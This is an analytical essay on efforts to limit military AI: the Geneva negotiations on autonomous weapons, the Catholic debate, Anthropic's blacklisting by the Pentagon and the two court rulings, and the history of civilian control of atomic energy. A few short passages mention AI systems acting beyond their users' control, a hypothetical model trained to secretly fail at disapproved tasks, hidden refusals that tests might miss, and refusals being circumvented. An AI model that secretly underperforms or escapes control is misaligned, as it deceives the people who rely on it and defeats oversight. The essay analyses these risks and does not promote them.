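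The ban on targeting people is easier to defend on legal grounds than on moral ones. The ICRC and António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, see a moral difference between targeting people and targeting objects, but an autonomous weapon that destroys a tank also kills its crew. If it is an affront to human dignity for a machine to choose who dies, that applies to the crew as much as to a soldier on foot. The legal argument about surrender and mistaken identity separates the two cases, though not perfectly, since a crew can also surrender.

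Predictability is a matter of degree. Artillery shells sometimes miss, for example, but nobody calls artillery autonomous. A treaty would have to set a limit on uncertainty, and AI that passes its tests can still behave unexpectedly in new surroundings. After the November conference, the ICRC argued that concern had grown during 2026 because AI systems had proved able to act beyond the control of the people who develop, test or use them (ABC Color, *CICR lamenta falta de consenso para negociar acuerdo vinculante de armas autónomas*, 2026).

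### Leo's standard for human control

In paragraph 198 of *Magnifica Humanitas*, Pope Leo writes that nobody may entrust "lethal or otherwise irreversible decisions" to artificial systems. Read literally, this would forbid even the ship's gun that shoots down missiles, because destroying a missile is irreversible, but he is unlikely to have meant that. *Pope Leo says AI ‘must be disarmed’ ahead of weapons talks* (Silverman, 2026) reports that on 30 October 2026 he encouraged the states about to meet in Geneva to take concrete steps towards banning lethal autonomous weapons. He did not exempt weapons aimed at tanks, so he seems to want a wider ban than the Red Cross does.

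In his October message, Leo also asked for human oversight that is "effective, informed, and responsible". The encyclical uses "self-aware" instead of "informed", so "informed" probably refers to what the person in charge understands. Each of these conditions can fail while the others hold. An officer who knows exactly what a drone is doing but cannot recall it does not have effective oversight. The officer with 36 seconds can stop the strike and will answer for it, but she is not well informed. Oversight isn't responsible when a general, a programmer and a supplier each had a say and can each blame the others.

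Leo's standard therefore covers decision-support systems, which the two-part rule does not. It is also harder to enforce. An inspector could in principle test whether a weapon can select its own targets, but would struggle to determine how well an officer understood a past recommendation.

### The Catholic disagreement

Craig Douglas Albert, a professor at Augusta University, feels torn between his faith and his profession. In *A Catholic Security Scholar's Case for Responsible Military AI*, Albert (2026) argues that democracies must be prepared to use AI in war to protect the same human dignity that Leo wants to defend. He wants them to keep developing military AI, with much stronger guardrails.

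Albert disagrees with Leo over paragraph 192, where Leo explains why he calls just war theory outdated. Leo writes that people have too often used the theory to justify any kind of war, and that humanity has better tools for resolving conflicts, such as dialogue, diplomacy and forgiveness. Albert takes him to mean that modern communications and technology should have made war unnecessary. Albert grants that the tools exist but does not think they have made the theory obsolete. He has a point, since an invaded country can't make the invader listen to its offers to talk.

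Leo's exception for strict self-defence also brings back much of what he discards. To tell whether a war qualifies, someone has to ask whether the aggression is grave and certain, whether peaceful alternatives have failed, and whether fighting would cause more evil than it prevents. Albert lists all three among the conditions of a just war. Leo could answer that governments judge such questions in their own favour, but they would surely do the same with his exception.

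The disagreement about AI itself is partly factual. Leo claims in paragraph 198 that AI "can only" make conflict quicker and more impersonal, and so lower the threshold for violence. Defenders of military AI believe that it can make attacks more accurate and spare civilians. Both could be right. If an army carries out 100 strikes and hits the wrong people in 10% of them, it makes 10 mistakes. If new software halves the error rate but finds targets so quickly that the army carries out 500 strikes, the army makes 25 mistakes, even though each strike is safer. Whether AI spares civilians overall therefore depends on how many more strikes armies carry out in the time it saves them.

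### A convention that needs everyone's consent

The Geneva talks take place under the 1980 Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), which restricts weapons that cause excessive suffering or strike indiscriminately. Its 128 member states add rules for particular weapons in separate protocols, including those on mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. Supporters of a treaty want a new protocol on autonomous weapons.

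The convention's members decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a proposal. A protocol binds only the states that accept it, so a government that disliked the rules could stay outside. If it blocks the protocol instead, it also stops the others from using the convention to make rules for themselves. Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026), a statement issued with two other groups, accuses some states of "weaponizing" the consensus rule to prevent progress.

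Some states outside the great powers also defend the rule. Singapore's delegate argued in September that a binding treaty would hardly be effective without the states with significant autonomous weapons capabilities. South Africa wanted negotiations to begin but warned that moving them to another forum could deepen the divisions.

Past treaties support both sides. In 1995 the CCW's members banned blinding lasers before any army had used them widely, so consensus can produce a preventive ban. But the CCW agreed only weak limits on landmines, and a group of countries led by Canada negotiated a complete ban outside it in 1997. Most countries joined that ban, but the United States, Russia and China never did. In 2025 Poland, Finland and the three Baltic states moved to withdraw because they feared Russia. A ban without the great powers can evidently change what many armies do for decades, but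 it is hard to maintain when a threatening neighbour has not joined.

### What the experts agreed in September 2026

For three years, a group of government experts chaired by the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch tried to draft what a set of rules might contain. They were instructed to formulate the elements of an instrument "without prejudging its nature", according to a meeting report published by UNODA (2025), the UN's disarmament office. The word "instrument" is useful to diplomats because it can mean either a binding treaty or a mere declaration. The experts met formally for 30 days and adopted their report by consensus on 4 September 2026.

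After years of trying, they agreed on a working description of a lethal autonomous weapon system. On the last day, In den Bosch recorded how they understood it. The description is based on what a system "is capable of", whatever its designers built it for, so a manufacturer could not avoid it by naming some other main purpose. He also explained the difference between a "specific group of targets" and a class of targets. If soldiers have identified a particular enemy formation and send a weapon against it, they have determined the targets themselves. If they send the weapon to look for tanks in general and it determines which ones to engage, it counts as autonomous. These explanations appear in an unofficial machine transcript from the United Nations.

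In den Bosch summarised the other elements the following week, when the CCW's members met to prepare for the November conference. The United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties to the Convention*, a machine transcript of that meeting, records him listing the application of humanitarian law, the need for control and human judgment, measures to reduce risk over a weapon's lifetime, and human accountability. Users must also be able to understand a weapon's expected effects in different circumstances. The ICRC welcomed the principle that nobody can transfer accountability to a machine.

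Several provisions were left out of the final text to reach agreement. Brazil complained that the text no longer mentioned the reliability, predictability and traceability of these weapons, which every earlier version had included, and that it failed to recognise the existing ban on weapons whose effects nobody can anticipate or limit. Norway regretted the lack of a rule that a person must authorise any material change to a weapon's mission or targets. The ICRC's two proposed bans, on unpredictable systems and on those that target people, had broad support but were also left out. Austria said that a few delegations had brought in fundamental changes at the last minute.

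Governments interpret the remaining wording differently. Türkiye accepted the words "control and human judgment" on the understanding that they set no new legal standard and do not require constant direct human control over every phase of a weapon's use. Russia also called human control important, but said that each state should choose its own methods. The wording is loose enough to suit Austria, Türkiye and Russia, so it gives engineers very little guidance on how to design a weapon.

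### Whether existing law is enough

Russia's delegate told the September meeting, through an interpreter, that "we do not see any convincing arguments" for additional preventive limits. He argued that humanitarian law already applies in full to weapons that use AI, and that these weapons have big advantages that could reduce the harm they do.

The American delegate did not reject an instrument outright, but said that "the group simply needs more time" on some issues, especially how existing law applies to these weapons and when an army must review a weapon again after modifying it. The United States asked for several years of work, with subgroups on technical questions and voluntary exchanges about national practice. In a short statement, Israel said it wanted to continue the discussion within the CCW and stressed that the experts' report "does not prejudge the nature" of what they had agreed.

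It is reasonable to ask when a modified system needs another review. Lawyers can review a new missile once, but software may change every few weeks, and it isn't obvious which update turns it into a new weapon. However, the American request for more time is hard to reconcile with Hegseth's 30-day target for deploying new commercial models, because the department may modify its systems many times before diplomats agree on an answer.

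Those who want more specific rules accept that humanitarian law applies, but say its general principles leave too much open. The ICRC told the meeting that the experts had mostly restated these principles without giving the specific guidance that people developing and using such weapons need. Austria wanted legal clarity to avoid "a myriad of national approaches". A law against dangerous driving already forbids racing past a school, but towns still post speed limits because drivers disagree about what is dangerous and a number is easier to enforce.

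The history of the CCW also counts against Russia's position. Humanitarian law already applied to mines and blinding lasers, but states still saw a need for separate protocols. India made a better argument for caution when it noted how quickly the technology is changing, since a detailed rule may become outdated. But that supports rules about outcomes, such as a person's ability to predict and stop an attack, because these rules need not mention any particular technology.

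The ICRC's delegate disagreed that more time was needed, saying the experts' mandate was "finished, concluded, finalised and done". The delegate argued that the open questions should be addressed in the negotiations and were no reason to postpone them.

### The November conference

By August more than 70 states, including 66 members of the CCW (slightly more than half of its membership), had said they were ready to negotiate on the basis of the experts' text, according to Stop Killer Robots (2026), a coalition of campaign groups. Support looked broader in the UN General Assembly, where no state has a veto. In October 163 states in its First Committee, which deals with disarmament, voted for a resolution calling for the negotiation of an instrument. A similar text had won 156 votes a year earlier, though Stop Killer Robots (2025) quotes it as asking the experts only to complete their elements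 "with a view to future negotiation". Such resolutions are not binding, so they place no obligation on the members that block agreement in Geneva.

The CCW's review conference, which meets every five years, opened on 16 November. Seven countries, among them Brazil, Austria and New Zealand, proposed negotiations on a legally binding agreement, according to NetNewsLedger's *UN-backed talks extend autonomous weapons discussions without binding rules* (2026). About 100 states reportedly favour a binding treaty. Ukraine was among those that supported a protocol or were open to one, according to LB.ua's *Росія заблокувала домовленість про обмеження автономної зброї під час переговорів в ООН* (2026). Ukraine's position matters because it is the standard example of a country that needs autonomous weapons to survive. Its government apparently sees no contradiction between using them and limiting them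 by treaty, provided the limits apply to others too.

Reports differ on which country did most to stop the proposal, though any one of the countries they name could have blocked it alone. LB.ua, relying on the Guardian, reports that Russia drew out the proceedings while the United States withheld support from binding rules. *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* (Ziegler, 2026) excerpts a Swiss report that names the United States as one of several opponents, and ABC Color adds Israel.

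The members reached agreement early on 21 November, after negotiating through the night. The conference's president, the Swiss ambassador Julien Thöni, told reporters that the members settled for the word "develop" because some delegations would not accept "negotiate" (Yeni Şafak, *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*, 2026). A group of experts now has until 2028 to develop an instrument and recommend its legal force. The group may recommend a binding protocol.

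Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called this a significant achievement and said the way to a binding treaty was "still open", according to Anews. Guterres had wanted a treaty concluded by the end of 2026. The ICRC said governments had missed an opportunity, and Stop Killer Robots called the mandate watered down. Procedural disputes also kept the conference from reviewing how well states carry out the convention's existing rules, while civilian casualties are rising.

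Governments have reason to argue all night over "negotiate" and "develop", even though their diplomats will do much the same work either way. A government that agrees to negotiate a treaty accepts that there should be one, while a government that agrees only to develop an instrument can still insist in 2028 that it be a list of voluntary good practices. Delay also does the objectors little harm, because they can build and use the weapons in the meantime. However, the experts must now produce an instrument of some kind instead of just gathering "elements", and a government that opposed it in 2028 would show more clearly that it opposes any limits at all.

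### Voluntary commitments

Governments have found it easier to agree on non-binding principles. The Netherlands and South Korea began a series of summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM) in The Hague in 2023, where about 60 countries, including the United States and China, endorsed a call for responsible use. A similar number backed a "Blueprint for Action" in Seoul in 2024, but China did not. At the third summit, in the Spanish city of A Coruña in February 2026, only 35 of the 85 countries present signed, and the United States and China were not among them. Voluntary agreements are supposed to attract states that would refuse a treaty, so losing the two leading AI powers is a bad sign.

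The United States launched the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of AI and Autonomy in 2023, and more than 50 states have endorsed it. They promise to test their systems, train the people who use them, have senior officials oversee the most consequential uses, and keep the ability to switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways. The declaration is broader than the Geneva talks because it covers military AI in general, including decision-support systems. But it prohibits no weapons and creates no body to check whether states keep their promises.

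American forces also have their own rule, Directive 3000.09, which was revised in January 2023. It requires designers to build autonomous weapons so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The directive does not require a person to approve each target, and deciding when and where to switch a weapon on might count as appropriate judgment. Senior officials must review most new autonomous weapons before development and again before use, with exceptions for some weapons that people supervise, such as those that defend ships and bases against sudden attack.

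A required review by named officials is more concrete than anything in the experts' elements, but it is also easier to undo. The department can rewrite its own directive without asking Congress or any ally, and Hegseth's "Barrier Removal Board" appears able to waive the review because the directive is not a statute.

The clearest promises concern nuclear weapons. In 2022 the United States, Britain and France committed to keeping humans in control of decisions to use them. Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed the same principle in Peru in November 2024. Russia joined neither statement. These promises were easy to make, because no president wants to hand the decision to a machine, and presidents will probably keep it for themselves.

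Human control is harder to secure over the information behind a launch decision than over the decision itself. If an AI system reports incoming enemy missiles and the president has ten minutes to respond, he alone decides, as promised, but everything he knows comes from software that he cannot check in time. The American commitment of 2022 covered actions critical to informing the president's decision as well as those that carry it out, while Biden and Xi mentioned only the decision to use nuclear weapons.

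### What the rules leave out

Even a strong protocol in 2028 would cover only a small part of military AI. The CCW deals with weapons in armed conflict, and the experts are considering only lethal systems that can select and engage targets themselves. Software that draws up target lists falls outside that category as long as a person approves each strike. So do programs that analyse intelligence, plan campaigns, manage supplies or break into computer networks. Humanitarian law still governs attacks that soldiers plan with such programs, and the Political Declaration calls for care in using them. But no binding rule sets how long an officer must spend reviewing a recommendation or what evidence she must see.

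Police forces and border guards could use autonomous weapons outside any war, where the CCW does not apply. The UN human rights office warns that weapons that target people could reach armed groups and criminals unless states prohibit them. A treaty would not bind criminal gangs, but it might make the weapons harder to buy if it led fewer countries to make them. Some companies refuse to supply AI for autonomous weapons, but a refusal covers only the company's own products, and the company can reverse it.

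None of these rules limits the pace of development. The experts' elements include no way to inspect what a country has built, and an overnight software update could let a remotely piloted drone choose its own targets. A government could sign the protocol, keep a person in charge of every nuclear launch and observe every principle in the Political Declaration, and still spend as much as it liked to get ahead of its rivals.

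## Contract limits on military use and who may set them

Governments could use their own laws to regulate the military software that the Geneva talks leave out, but Europe's two main legal texts on AI exempt it, and the United States has no general AI law. What an army may do with a commercial model therefore depends largely on its contract with the company that made it. In 2026 the Pentagon told Anthropic to give up its last two restrictions on military use, and blacklisted the company when it refused.

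### What AI law leaves out

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 imposes stricter duties on AI the more harm its use could do. Article 2(3) exempts systems sold or used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. The exemption depends on the purpose, so it covers private contractors as well as armies. In the same year the Council of Europe, a human-rights organisation with 46 member states, opened its own convention on AI for signature. Its Article 3 excludes national defence altogether. It also lets governments exempt work that protects national security, as long as they respect international law and democratic institutions.

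The AI Act exempts military uses because the EU's treaties leave national security to the member states, and the Act's preamble describes international law as the more suitable framework for lethal force. But software that ranks targets for an officer also falls outside the Geneva talks, so neither the EU nor the diplomats in Geneva are writing specific rules for it.

Suppose a company sells the same model to a hospital, which uses it to rank emergency patients by urgency, and to an army, which uses it to rank possible targets by importance. The EU AI Act treats the hospital's system as high-risk and requires testing, records and human oversight, but it requires none of these for the army's system. Because the company also sells to civilians, it still has to meet the Act's duties for general-purpose models, such as documenting how it trained the model. If the army lends its system to the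 police, the Act applies to how the police use it.

A company that wants to limit military use has to do so itself. The simplest way is a usage policy, a list of forbidden uses that customers accept as part of the contract. A customer can break the policy, and the company may never find out. A company can also train a model to refuse certain tasks, which stops the customer without a lawsuit, at least until someone finds a way around the refusal. If the model runs on the company's servers, the company can watch for forbidden uses and cut the customer off. It has the least control over an open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run, because a user can retrain it to drop its refusals.

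### From Project Maven to defence contracts

In 2017 the Pentagon began Project Maven, which used machine learning to find people, vehicles and buildings in drone video. Google's part in it became public in early 2018, and about 4,000 employees signed a letter asking the company to stay out of "the business of war". That June Google published principles in which it promised not to build weapons, or surveillance systems that violate international norms, but said it would still work with armed forces on matters such as cybersecurity and training. It let the Maven contract lapse the following year.

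Google's withdrawal from Project Maven kept its own engineers off the work but hardly changed what the Pentagon could do. Other companies, notably Palantir, took over, and American forces now use the resulting system to help find and choose targets.

Promises of this kind are also easy to withdraw. Google dropped its promise about weapons in February 2025. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, and a colleague argued that democracies should lead the development of AI and that companies sharing their values should help to protect national security. OpenAI had dropped its general ban on "military and warfare" uses in January 2024, though it kept a ban on developing weapons. Late that year it joined the arms maker Anduril to improve defences against drones. In November 2024 Meta exempted American agencies and their contractors from its own ban, allowing them to use its open-weight Llama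 models for defence. By then researchers linked to China's army had already built a military tool on an earlier Llama model despite the ban.

By July 2025 the Pentagon had awarded Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million to develop AI agents, according to AFN.by's *Минобороны США выделило $200 млн американским ИИ-стартапам*.

### The two exceptions

American defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) gives the fullest public account of what followed, and most of its facts are undisputed. Anthropic's usage policy for the military was looser than its policy for ordinary customers. It permitted foreign intelligence analysis and even offensive cyber operations, but always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous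 warfare. Anthropic could not see what the department asked Claude to do, so it relied on the department to keep to the contract. The department did not treat the policy's limits as a danger at the time, and gave Anthropic a top-secret clearance after vetting the company for 18 months.

In autumn 2025, Anthropic and the Pentagon discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's AI platform. The Pentagon now wanted permission for "all lawful uses", and Hegseth's January 2026 strategy made a similar clause standard for AI contracts. Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept two.

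Anthropic's objection to autonomous warfare was mainly technical. Amodei told the department that Claude was not yet reliable enough for it, given the harm a mistake might do. That objection would no longer apply if a later model proved reliable. The objection to surveillance is more fundamental, because Anthropic thought that legislators had not had AI in mind when they wrote the existing law. American agencies can buy location records from data brokers, often without a warrant. An analyst who needs a day to piece together one person's movements from such records can do it for about 250 people a year. Software that needs a minute could do it for more than 500,000, and the law would treat each case the same way. A contract clause that permits every lawful use does not limit this increase in scale.

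According to WFMD, Pentagon spokesman Sean Parnell said in February that the department had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans, which he called illegal, or in autonomous weapons "that operate without human involvement". If both sides meant what they said, they disagreed more about who should make the final decision than about what the military should do.

The department also worried about how the limits would work in practice. Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated for it, said in a court declaration that Anthropic's leaders told the department in December to call them in real time if it needed an exception to either limit. He called this an "approval role" in operations. Judge Rita Lin, who wrote the order, found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any say over operations beyond its usage policy. Still, a commander would have good reason to dislike the arrangement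 Michael described.

On 24 February 2026 Hegseth met Amodei. He called Anthropic's concerns "understandable", but said that other suppliers would never hold "any veto power" over the department. He gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept all lawful uses. If it refused, he would declare it a supply chain risk, or he might use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the limits. That 1950 law gives the president powers over private industry for national defence. Amodei answered publicly on 26 February. He accepted that the department, not private companies, makes military decisions, but wrote that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" provide the access the department wanted. He had repeatedly offered to help the department move to another supplier.

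At 3:47 p.m. on 27 February, before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, giving the Pentagon and others six months to phase it out. He wrote that "WE will decide the fate of our Country", not an "out-of-control, Radical Left AI company". About an hour later, Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying to "seize veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military" and barred anyone who did business with the military from doing any business with Anthropic. Yet on 4 March, the day after the formal designation was signed, Michael emailed Amodei about a new draft of the contract, saying "we are very close here".

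### Two laws and two rulings

Hegseth designated Anthropic a supply chain risk under two statutes whose definitions of the term differ by a few words. Anthropic challenged the designations in separate courts on 9 March.

| | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | 41 U.S.C. § 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Who might pose the risk | "an adversary" | "any person" |
| What they might do to a system | sabotage, maliciously alter "or otherwise subvert" it | sabotage, maliciously alter, take data from "or otherwise manipulate" it |
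| Court | Federal district court, San Francisco | D.C. Circuit (a federal appeals court), Washington |
| Ruling on the designation | Unlawful (27 August 2026) | Lawful, by two votes to one (25 September 2026) |

In San Francisco, Lin suspended the first designation on 26 March, along with the orders Trump and Hegseth had posted. AP (2026) quotes her as rejecting "the Orwellian notion" that the government may brand an American company a potential saboteur for disagreeing with it. Her injunction did not require the Pentagon to keep using Claude. In Washington, three appeals judges declined on 8 April to suspend the second designation while they considered it, so the Pentagon could go on removing Claude. They thought "judicial management" of how the department obtains vital AI during a war was a more serious concern than a financial risk to one company, according to the Civil Rights Litigation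 Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

By the time Lin gave her final ruling in August, the government had retreated from its main technical argument, Michael's warning in a memo that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behaviour during a war. Undisputed evidence showed that Anthropic cannot alter or shut down a model after delivering it. Any new version has to replace the old one entirely, and the department tests it first. The government was left arguing that it did not trust Anthropic, partly because of what Michael's memo called the company's "increasingly hostile manner through the press". Lin concluded that officials had retaliated against protected speech and wanted to make an example of the company. MeriTalk's *Federal Judge Rules DOD Anthropic Supply Risk Designation Is Illegal* reports that she permanently blocked the designation, and Axios'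 *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* says the government was expected to appeal.

Lin thought it telling that Hegseth had threatened to treat Claude as essential to national security only days before he called its maker a danger. This is not decisive, because a government can need a product and distrust the company behind it, and the need makes the distrust more serious. Michael's email of 4 March, which suggests that the department was close to signing a contract, is harder for the government to explain. Its lawyers later argued that Anthropic might secretly alter its models whatever the contract said, but a department that believed this would probably not have got that far.

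At the May hearing in Washington, the government's lawyer, Sharon Swingle, argued that a model's failure during operations could put service members' lives at risk. WPXI's *Appeals court judges appear to be divided over Pentagon's legal dispute* also quotes Anthropic's lawyer, Kelly Dunbar, who said that Hegseth had turned a national security power against an American company "to gain leverage in a contract dispute".

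Judge Gregory Katsas, writing for the majority, accepted that Anthropic had no hostile motive but held that § 4713 does not require one. The law depends "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", according to the opinion as quoted in AP's *Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic a Supply Chain Risk* (2026). National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* reports that Katsas held that Anthropic "manipulates" Claude, in the ordinary sense of the word, by training it not to perform certain tasks.

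The two courts agree about Anthropic's motives but disagree about why the government acted. The D.C. Circuit found that the Pentagon acted because Anthropic refused the clause, and noted that the company's years of public advocacy had brought no retaliation. Lin noted that the two limits had been in place for two years without complaint, and that nobody mentioned a supply chain risk until the dispute reached the newspapers. The refusal and the publicity came within a few weeks of each other, so the timing fits either account. Michael's memo supports Lin's account because it lists Anthropic's conduct in the press among the things that had raised the risk.

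The judges also saw the technical facts differently. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) notes that the majority relied on Anthropic's training of the model and on updates it could in theory send. That matters only if the department's own tests would miss a hidden refusal, since otherwise the department could reject the model. If the tests would miss it, the department has to rely on the maker's honesty. But the government conceded that Claude is no riskier in this respect than any other "black box" model, so it would have to place the same trust in any company that replaced Anthropic.

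Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She would have limited the meaning of "manipulate" to subversion and deceit, in keeping with the words around it. She warned that the government could now blacklist any contractor for enforcing terms it disliked. According to National Law Review, even a software company that can cut off customers who don't pay might count as a supply chain risk.

Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit on 13 October to rehear the case, arguing that the majority had turned a law aimed at hostile foreigners into one that reaches every government contractor, according to The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*. *Catholic Scholars, Ex-Nat'l Security Officials Back Anthropic* (Foretek, 2026) reports that former CIA director Leon Panetta and a group of Catholic theologians supported the request. The government opposed it on 18 November,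 according to *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* (Foretek, 2026). In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, Morse (2026) expects the full court to take the case because it has overturned pro-executive decisions in three major cases since 2018. No decision had been made public by the start of December.

The ban covers the Pentagon's systems and the work that contractors do for it, but not the rest of the federal government. On 20 November Michael said on television that Anthropic was "definitely" still a risk. He complained that its terms forbid "battlefield management applications" and weapons development, according to Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). His list is longer than the two exceptions in the court record, and it isn't clear which terms he had in mind. Anthropic had gone public on 19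 November at a valuation of almost $2 trillion, so the blacklisting evidently has not crippled the company, though it might have done more damage if Lin had not stopped the wider boycott.

### What rivals accepted

OpenAI announced an agreement with the Pentagon within hours of the break with Anthropic, and later published part of the contract. The contract permits use for all lawful purposes. One clause bars the system from independently directing autonomous weapons where law, regulation or department policy requires human control. This resembles Anthropic's limit, but it depends on rules the government writes. OpenAI maintains that the contract fixes those rules as they stood when it signed, and the published text does cite the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons by its 2023 date. But even that version does not require a person to approve each target.

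Critics thought the surveillance clause was weak too, since it mostly listed existing laws. Within days OpenAI added a sentence that forbids intentional surveillance of Americans, including with personal data the government buys. This comes close to what Anthropic wanted on purchased data. The word "intentional" still leaves room for searches that include Americans by accident, a problem Amodei had raised with the department.

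Amodei told his staff in a leaked memo that the "safety layer" in OpenAI's agreement was "safety theater", according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. He runs a competitor and had just lost a customer, so his opinion deserves somewhat less weight. But a group of OpenAI and Google employees also filed a brief supporting Anthropic, in their personal capacities.

OpenAI said that its models would run only in the cloud, that it would operate the safety filters, and that its own security-cleared staff would be involved. If that is true, the Pentagon accepted a supplier with more practical ability to interrupt its work than Anthropic had. This suggests that the Pentagon objected mainly to a company claiming the right to forbid a lawful use.

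The other large developers have asked for fewer limits. xAI reportedly agreed to allow all lawful uses in classified work in February 2026. Google reportedly accepted similar terms in April, with wording that discourages mass surveillance and autonomous weapons but gives Google no veto. Meta has allowed American defence agencies to use its Llama models since 2024. Since Hegseth wants the "all lawful uses" clause in every AI contract, a company that objects to it will probably have to give up the work.

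### When a refusal becomes rule

Hegseth's complaint about "unelected tech executives" has force in a democracy, and it resembles Leo's objection to developers who answer to nobody. Legislators have decided which military uses are lawful, so a company that forbids some of those uses substitutes its judgment for theirs. Thayer (2026) makes the case more moderately in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, written for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to Trump. He accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but he objects to a supplier that becomes critical to military missions and then keeps control over lawful uses, because commanders cannot be sure what will work.

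Anthropic's defenders answer that declining to sell something is not governing. A printer who won't print the government's leaflets doesn't rule the country, because the government can use another printer. But if he owns the only press, he decides which leaflets the public can read. Even with other printers around, he would have similar power if he had printed the ballot papers for an election and threatened to lock them up the night before the vote, because nobody could replace them by morning.

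In February 2026 Anthropic was closer to the first of these situations. Hegseth said that he had many other suppliers. Replacing Claude still took time, since Anthropic had been the first frontier developer on the Pentagon's classified networks. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) describes a fast-tracked migration that would have taken about seven months from Hegseth's order. A supplier that gave seven months' notice would have had little hold over the department, but one that could switch Claude off overnight could have delayed some of its work for months. The delay would have come during a war, since the military used Claude in operations against Iran even after the talks collapsed. Anthropic had no way to switch Claude off like this, and it had offered to help with the handover.

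The phone call that Michael described gives the government a better argument. With a fixed prohibition, a commander knows in advance what a tool may not do, so he can plan around it or buy another tool. If a company grants exceptions one at a time, it decides during an operation whether that operation can go ahead. Anthropic probably meant to be flexible, but the offer would have given its executives more power than a flat refusal would.

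It would be worse for a company to train a model to secretly fail at tasks the company disapproved of, because the company would then be making military policy while officials believed they were making it. The Pentagon said it feared something like this, and it would be an abuse of power even in a market full of competitors. Anthropic, however, had put its limits in a contract that the department could read.

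Anthropic's refusal is easy to defend partly because it did so little to restrict the Pentagon. If every frontier developer insisted on the same two exceptions, the Pentagon could not turn to another one, and a handful of companies would have made a rule for the whole country. Many people who admire Anthropic's stand would welcome that outcome, and it might well protect Americans' privacy, but they could no longer defend it as one company's choice not to sell.

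The government did more than choose another supplier. Hegseth's order of 27 February would have cut Anthropic off from every company that sells to the military, even for unrelated work, and Lin found that the statute gave him no such power. Anthropic feared that the government's measures would cost it billions of dollars in revenue in 2026 alone. An elected government's right to decide how its army fights does not imply a right to ruin a company for declining to help.

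### What a legislature could settle

The public can rarely read the contracts that limit military use of AI, and has no say in them. A law would bind the Pentagon whichever model it used, and people who disliked the law could campaign to change it.

Congress could require agencies to get a warrant before buying Americans' location records. The House passed such a bill in 2024, but the Senate did not. Congress could also write the requirement of human judgment over force into law, so that no defence secretary could waive it by memorandum. Senator Elissa Slotkin proposed limits in both areas in March 2026. In the EU, setting such limits falls mainly to national parliaments, because the treaties leave national security to the member states.

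Legislation could also make dealings between the military and its suppliers more predictable. Congress could restrict "supply chain risk" to sabotage and deceit, which is roughly how Henderson reads the existing law. In exchange, it could require companies to disclose any refusals they have trained into a model and to give several months' notice before withdrawing a model the military depends on. The Pentagon would then know what it was buying, and a company could turn down a use without being labeled a supply chain risk.

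Legislatures are slow, and a majority loyal to the president may not want to restrain him, so contracts will probably remain the main limit on military use of AI for some time. Congress might also debate mass surveillance with AI and decide to permit it. Anthropic could still decline to sell Claude for that purpose, but it could no longer argue that the law had failed to keep up with the technology.

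## Civilian and international control: the nuclear example

In 1945 the United States Congress had to decide who should control atomic energy. The army had built the bomb in the Manhattan Project, and it held the factories, the uranium and most of the secrets. Within a year of Hiroshima, Congress had voted to hand all of this to a civilian commission, and American officials had proposed giving the most dangerous parts of the work to an international body. Pope Leo appeals to this history when he asks for AI to be disarmed, and most plans for international control of AI borrow from it.

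### Taking the atom from the army

Lawyers at the War Department drafted the first bill, which Representative Andrew May and Senator Edwin Johnson introduced in October 1945. It proposed a part-time commission of nine members, with a full-time administrator to run the work. Military officers could have held any of these posts, and the president would have had little power to remove the commissioners. May's committee at first allowed a single day for hearings.

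Scientists from the Manhattan Project, among them Leo Szilard and Harold Urey, campaigned against the bill. They feared that the army would dominate the commission and that heavy penalties for breaching secrecy would frighten physicists away from ordinary research. But Robert Oppenheimer, who had directed the laboratory that designed the bomb, supported the bill at first because he wanted Congress to act quickly. The campaigners got the hearings reopened, and President Truman withdrew his support.

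A rival bill by Senator Brien McMahon became the Atomic Energy Act, which Truman signed on 1 August 1946. It created the Atomic Energy Commission, with five full-time civilian members whom the president chose and the Senate confirmed. The commission took over from the army on 1 January 1947. By law it owned all the fissionable material in the country (the uranium and plutonium used in bombs and reactor fuel) and almost all the plants that produced it. Companies could run the plants under contract but not own them.

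The scientists lost the argument over secrecy. The act made information about producing weapons or fissionable material secret from the moment someone thought of it, unless the commission released it. It allowed the death penalty for spying and stopped the United States from sharing such information with Britain and Canada, which had helped build the bomb.

AI is different because private companies own the leading models and the army is one of their customers. An AI law copied from the 1946 act would take the models from the companies and give the government a monopoly. This would deal with executives who think they are entitled to rule, but it would also give great power to any president who wanted to misuse AI.

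### Civilian owners, military work

The commission went on designing bombs in its laboratories and making them in its factories. The United States had 13 nuclear weapons in 1947, 299 in 1950 and more than 18,000 in 1960. In 1948 Truman refused to let the armed forces keep the finished weapons, though the military gained custody of most of them during the 1950s.

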